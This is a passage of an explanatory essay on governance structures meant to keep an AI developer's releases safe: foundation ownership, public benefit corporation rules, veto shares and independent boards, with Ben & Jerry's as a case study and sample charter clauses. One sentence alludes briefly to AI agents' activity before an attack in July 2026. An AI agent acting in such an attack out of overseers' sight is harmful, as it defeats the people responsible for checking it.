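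A gap that large could appear even if foundation ownership had no effect on survival. Suppose entrepreneurs start 1,000 companies, and 100 of them last 30 years. The founders of ten of those 100 then give their companies to foundations. All ten foundation-owned companies have survived for 30 years, compared with 90 of the other 990, or about 9%. Founders usually hand over successful, established businesses, so researchers have to compare them with companies that were equally old and successful at the time of the transfer.

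Even careful matching cannot account for every difference between companies, because a founder who gives away a company may also have run it differently from the start. Measuring survival also makes foundation-owned companies look better, because foundations rarely sell and a company that merges into another may count as having disappeared.

The research is more useful on how to organise a foundation. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) studied more than a hundred Danish companies and found higher profits where the foundation kept more distance from the company's managers, for instance by having separate directors. They argue that this distance helps directors judge the company as an owner would. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter adds that separation may keep the foundation from adopting the company's commercial outlook. By that standard, OpenAI's boards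 are poorly designed because they share nine directors, and Novo Nordisk's structure got worse when its two boards began to share a chair.

None of these studies measured whether foundations gave up profit to protect the public. A company can survive for a century and earn good returns without ever facing a choice like whether to release a dangerous AI model.

### Companies that need a great deal of outside money

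The Danish results probably apply least well to OpenAI's financing. Novo Nordisk has paid for its growth largely from its own profits, and Patagonia's owners could give the company away because it did not need new investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. It reportedly expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

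These sums show that investors will pay for shares in a company they cannot control. But a company that needs new money every year has to keep investors willing to provide it. If its foundation halted a major model, the company could find that its next funding round was smaller or more expensive. A Danish foundation that controls a profitable company does not face this pressure, because the company can fund itself from its profits.

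OpenAI may soon go public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June but had not decided when to list. Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* puts the listing in 2027. A public prospectus should reveal more about the safety committee's contract, and will show whether the Class N rights continue unchanged, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm.

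The memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock with the foundation's own board. A founder who wants to copy the structure should restrict that power in the foundation's governing document before any investor asks for changes:

> 22. Most of the Foundation's directors will have no board seat, job or stock at the Company. The Foundation may not give up or weaken its voting rights unless the Monitor agrees in writing and the Attorney General has had 90 days to object in court. The Company will pay for safety staff whom the Foundation chooses, and will give them the same access to models and test results as its own staff.

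OpenAI's foundation would not meet the requirement in the first sentence today. An attorney general would have 90 days to study a proposal and go to court, more than four times as long as California's has now. The last sentence is the most expensive for the company, and it would have mattered most in July 2026, because staff with their own access might have seen the agents' activity before the attack.

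## Benefit-corporation status, veto shares and independent boards

A founder who won't give the controlling votes to a foundation can still accept weaker limits. The company can become a public benefit corporation (PBC), issue a veto share whose holder can block certain decisions, or give an independent board authority over one part of the business. PBC status protects cautious directors from investors, but a controlling shareholder with a friendly board can remove it. A veto share is harder to remove, but its holder can't force the company to act. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had an independent board since 2000, but by early 2026 all the board's independent directors had left.

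### What PBC status requires

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a corporation's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be a "reduction of negative effects", so an AI developer could name the prevention of serious harm from its models. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that neither the statute nor the courts have explained how directors should carry out their duty to balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects.

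Suppose the example company's board delays a model for six months to finish testing, and investors sue over the lost revenue. The directors have met their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of "ordinary, sound judgment" could approve. A careful board will easily pass this test, but a board that cut the testing short might pass it too. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that PBC status gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

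A charter can make the duty to balance the three interests stricter. By default, a director without a conflict who fails to balance them has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, and owning company stock does not by itself create a conflict. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a founder could support an amendment that treats ignoring the safety mandate as disloyalty. Directors would then risk their own money, and some good candidates might refuse to serve.

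### Who can sue, and what the company must report

Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. The foundation in the example owns one of 100 million shares, so while the company is private it would need allies who own another 1,999,999.

At Anthropic's $83 offer price, about 24,100 shares would have met the $2 million threshold. At OpenAI, which was private when investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, a 2% stake was worth about $17 billion. Listing therefore makes these suits far easier to bring, but the stockholders who bring them may want faster releases. The people a dangerous model might hurt cannot sue under the statute, because directors owe them no duty under it.

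The threshold applies only to suits about the balancing duty, so it does not affect the foundation's claims under the voting agreement.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement about the public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, the facts relevant to those standards and an assessment of the results. The foundation would receive a copy, but the board chooses the standards, so a developer could report the number of safety papers it published and omit the tests it skipped.

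The charter or bylaws can require the company to issue a statement every year, publish it and have a third party certify it. Stockholders can adopt a bylaw without the board's approval, so the founder could promise to vote for one that requires all three.

### How a majority can drop the status

Delaware used to make PBC status harder to gain and to lose. Under Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed the approval of two thirds of its outstanding voting stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. The Delaware General Assembly also let stockholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC ask a court to value their shares, which the company then had to buy.

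In 2020 the legislature repealed these special rules. This made it easier for ordinary companies to become PBCs but removed a safeguard from existing ones. The board can now propose dropping the status, and a majority of the outstanding votes can approve it unless the charter requires more. The founder's 60 million votes in the example would now be enough for approval, whereas the old rule would have required another 6,666,667 votes, about one in six of those held by other stockholders.

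xAI gave up its status in May 2024, about fourteen months after it was incorporated. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's effect on society each year and the company to publish a report. By dropping the status, xAI escaped those duties too. Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but the weakness is similar, because Elon Musk controlled both the company and the votes that could change its charter.

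A voting agreement closes this gap by committing the founder to vote against removing PBC status. Under clause 1(b), at most 40 million votes could support dropping the status, but the amendment needs more than 50 million. The clause should name PBC status explicitly, since a board might propose to drop it while leaving the public-benefit wording in the charter.

The charter can also restore the two-thirds requirement, and Delaware law then requires the same two-thirds vote to repeal it. This helps most when the founder's share of the votes has shrunk. In the earlier example of a founder who sold stock while the company issued more, the founder kept 32.9% of the votes, so shareholders with 74.5% of the other votes could amend the charter without the founder. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need more than 99% of the other votes.

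### What a veto share can block

The holder of a veto share can block certain decisions but has no say in who runs the company. In Delaware, the charter can create a separate class with one share and list the decisions that need the holder's consent. If the board and the founder amended the charter without that consent, a court could declare the amendment invalid without proof that the founder had broken a promise. Like the rights of any separate class, the veto survives stock sales and new share issues.

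Steward-owned companies use veto shares mainly to prevent a sale. In a common version, people who work in the business hold the ordinary votes but cannot take its profits or sell their shares for a gain. A foundation holds a share with about 1% of the votes, and the other shareholders need its consent to sell the company or change those rules. The German search engine Ecosia adopted this structure in 2018, with the Purpose Foundation as the veto holder. The foundation does not have to judge everyday business decisions, so it can hold veto shares in many companies.

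An AI developer would need a more active veto holder, because a ban on selling the company keeps its models away from a reckless buyer but does not stop its current managers from acting recklessly.

Governments hold veto shares too. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a share that lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A veto cannot compel a company to act, so a separate contract contains Nippon Steel's promise to invest about $11 billion.

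A veto over AI releases would have the same limit. Because a veto can only block changes, the foundation could keep an untested model off the market but couldn't order the company to test it, hire safety staff, or repair or withdraw a dangerous model already in use.

A drafter can partly solve this by making permission expire. The charter might say:

> 23. The Company needs the Veto Holder's consent to:
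>
> (a) give up its status as a public benefit corporation;
>
> (b) sell, license or transfer a Covered Model, including to a company under the same control;
>
> (c) keep a Covered Model in use for more than 12 months after the Veto Holder last consented to it; or
>
> (d) change the rules on who may hold the Veto Share or who controls its holder.

Under clause 23(c), a company that ignored a known fault would eventually have to withdraw the model. This gives the veto holder great power, since hospitals and banks may depend on the model by then. The charter should therefore limit the reasons for refusal to listed risks, as clause 19 of the company contract does.

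### A share held for the public

A 2023 proposal would place an AI developer's veto share in a purpose trust governed by a panel that represents the public. This would give outsiders a say that public benefit corporation law does not give them. The trust's governing document could forbid the panel from selling the share or giving up the veto.

How well the panel represented the public would depend on who chose its members. A developer's executives might pick people who rarely object. Drawing names by lot, as courts do for juries, would prevent that, but the members would need experts to explain the test results, and those experts might work for the developer. Elected officials could appoint the members instead, though a government that wanted to win a race in AI might choose people who approve everything.

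Anthropic's trust is the closest existing arrangement at a large developer, but its self-selecting trustees elect directors instead of vetoing decisions.

A panel could also veto too readily, or use its veto for causes outside its mandate. Unilever accused the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's of something similar.

### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and became its only shareholder. To complete the deal, it accepted an unusual board structure, which Fried and Reiter describe from the company's governing documents. Unilever appointed two of the eleven directors, including the chief executive. The other nine were independent directors who elected one another, and only they could remove one of the nine. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent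 with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 after the directors objected.

The dispute became public in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. It would let the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel and the territory, expire at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence saying that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement".

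At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund, which also decided to sell, held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent ownership of the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territory under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

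The board sued Unilever the next month. The 2000 merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order, but a federal judge refused an injunction in August because the board had not shown irreparable harm. An AI safety board should expect the same scrutiny, even if its contract contains a similar clause.

Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could object on reasonable grounds. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator ruled the objection reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and social media posts about Israel.

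Unilever separated its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to bar directors who had served more than nine years, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors asked the court to let them challenge the changes.

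*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that a judge dismissed part of the lawsuit in August but let several claims about corporate control continue. Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech (FoodBev Media, *Ben & Jerry's appoints three new independent directors to board*), so they may still disagree with Magnum.

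By late October, Cohen and his co-founder Jerry Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reports that Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale. Cohen said he could only try to increase public pressure on the owner, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

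The owner of an AI developer could copy both moves that weakened this board. If a safety board could block a release, the owner could transfer the model to a sister company, as Unilever transferred the Israeli business to Zinger. The owner could also change the rules on who may serve on the board. Clauses 23(b) and 23(d) address these risks. They belong in the charter because the owner of all the voting stock can usually rewrite the bylaws alone.

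### The argument against self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter call directors like those at Ben & Jerry's "self-appointed mission guardians". The usual worry is that guardians will do too little to protect the mission, because founders, employees and investors press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, because investors cannot dismiss them and no company can design pay that rewards a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. A guardian can therefore misjudge the limits of its power, or pursue a personal cause, without facing consequences.

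Fried and Reiter conclude that the Ben & Jerry's directors harmed Unilever's investors and also defeated their own mission. The directors believed the mission required ending the sales, but Zinger gained the right to continue them forever. Fried and Reiter see a similar failure in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which put investors' money at risk and ended with several safety-minded researchers leaving.

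Fried and Reiter propose an investor override, like the one in Anthropic's original trust, that lets a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians. Guardians who know investors can dismiss them should be slower to start a ruinous fight. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they accept that society might benefit from having them at AI companies. But they doubt that guardians at one or two developers would achieve much, because competitors would take up any profitable projects those developers declined.

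### How strong is the evidence?

Fried and Reiter rely on only two companies, partly because they define the group narrowly. They exclude Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling foundation or trust has aims that fit investors' interests, and Patagonia, which has no outside investors. These exclusions are reasonable in a theory about conflicts between guardians and investors, but they leave out some of the best-known successes, so the two failures cannot show how often mission-controlled companies fail in general.

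The harm to Unilever is hard to measure. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite linked the fall to rising commodity prices. Another report linked the chief executive's departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

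There is better evidence that the directors defeated their own mission, since Zinger's legal position clearly improved. But he was already selling in the territory before the dispute, and he might well have kept his licence if the board had done nothing. The directors also won a promise from Unilever to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers, although the board later claimed that Unilever had not kept it.

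The argument is still a useful warning for a safety board. The Ben & Jerry's directors announced a decision that they could not carry out without Unilever's staff and cooperation. Before publicly refusing a release, a safety board should likewise check whether the company could move the model somewhere the veto does not apply.

### What an investor override would do in an AI company

The override has a serious weakness in an AI company, because investors gain most from removing the public panel when its caution is most expensive. Suppose the panel blocks a model that investors expect to add $100 billion to the company's value. Holders of 80% of the stock would together give up $80 billion if the veto stood, so they would have a strong reason to remove the panel even if its judgment was sound. They would have much less reason to do so if they expected the model to add only $100 million.

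The panel would therefore have less power in major disputes than in minor ones. It might also stop objecting to valuable models because it expected to lose. Investors would suffer in a catastrophe too, but many may doubt the panel's warning, and much of the harm would fall on people who own no stock. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override would substantially reduce guardians' ability to protect society.

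An override also works badly when one shareholder dominates. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so a supermajority rule would have let it dismiss the board in 2008 over the Waterbury factory. In the example company, the founder already has 60 million of the 80 million votes that an 80% override would require, so the founder's votes should not count toward it.

A narrower override could remove guardians who abuse their position while protecting those whose honest decisions cost money. The trust document and the charter could both provide:

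> 24. Stockholders may replace the panel's members only if an arbitrator finds that the panel acted outside the Trust's purpose, 80% of the votes, not counting the Founder's, favor the replacement, and the Monitor approves the new members. No replacement takes effect until the panel has decided any release already before it. Stockholders may not cancel the Veto Share.

The panel would need a deadline for each decision, such as the 15 business days in clause 19, so that it could not stay in office by leaving a release undecided.

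Under a rule like this, Unilever could have asked an arbitrator in 2021 whether the boycott fell within the powers of the Ben & Jerry's board. The ice cream company's articles described its social mission as "nonpartisan", and the sale documents tied the mission to its historical aims. Fried and Reiter think the boycott fit neither description. The directors could have responded before Unilever transferred the business, and the board could have stayed independent even if the arbitrator ruled against them.

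Under Clause 24, an honest panel could misread a test and keep a safe, valuable model off the market, and investors could do nothing until the members' terms ended. Anthropic's original override would have removed this risk. Investors would probably pay less for stock that carries it, so a founder who wants a veto that works in the most expensive cases has to accept a lower price.
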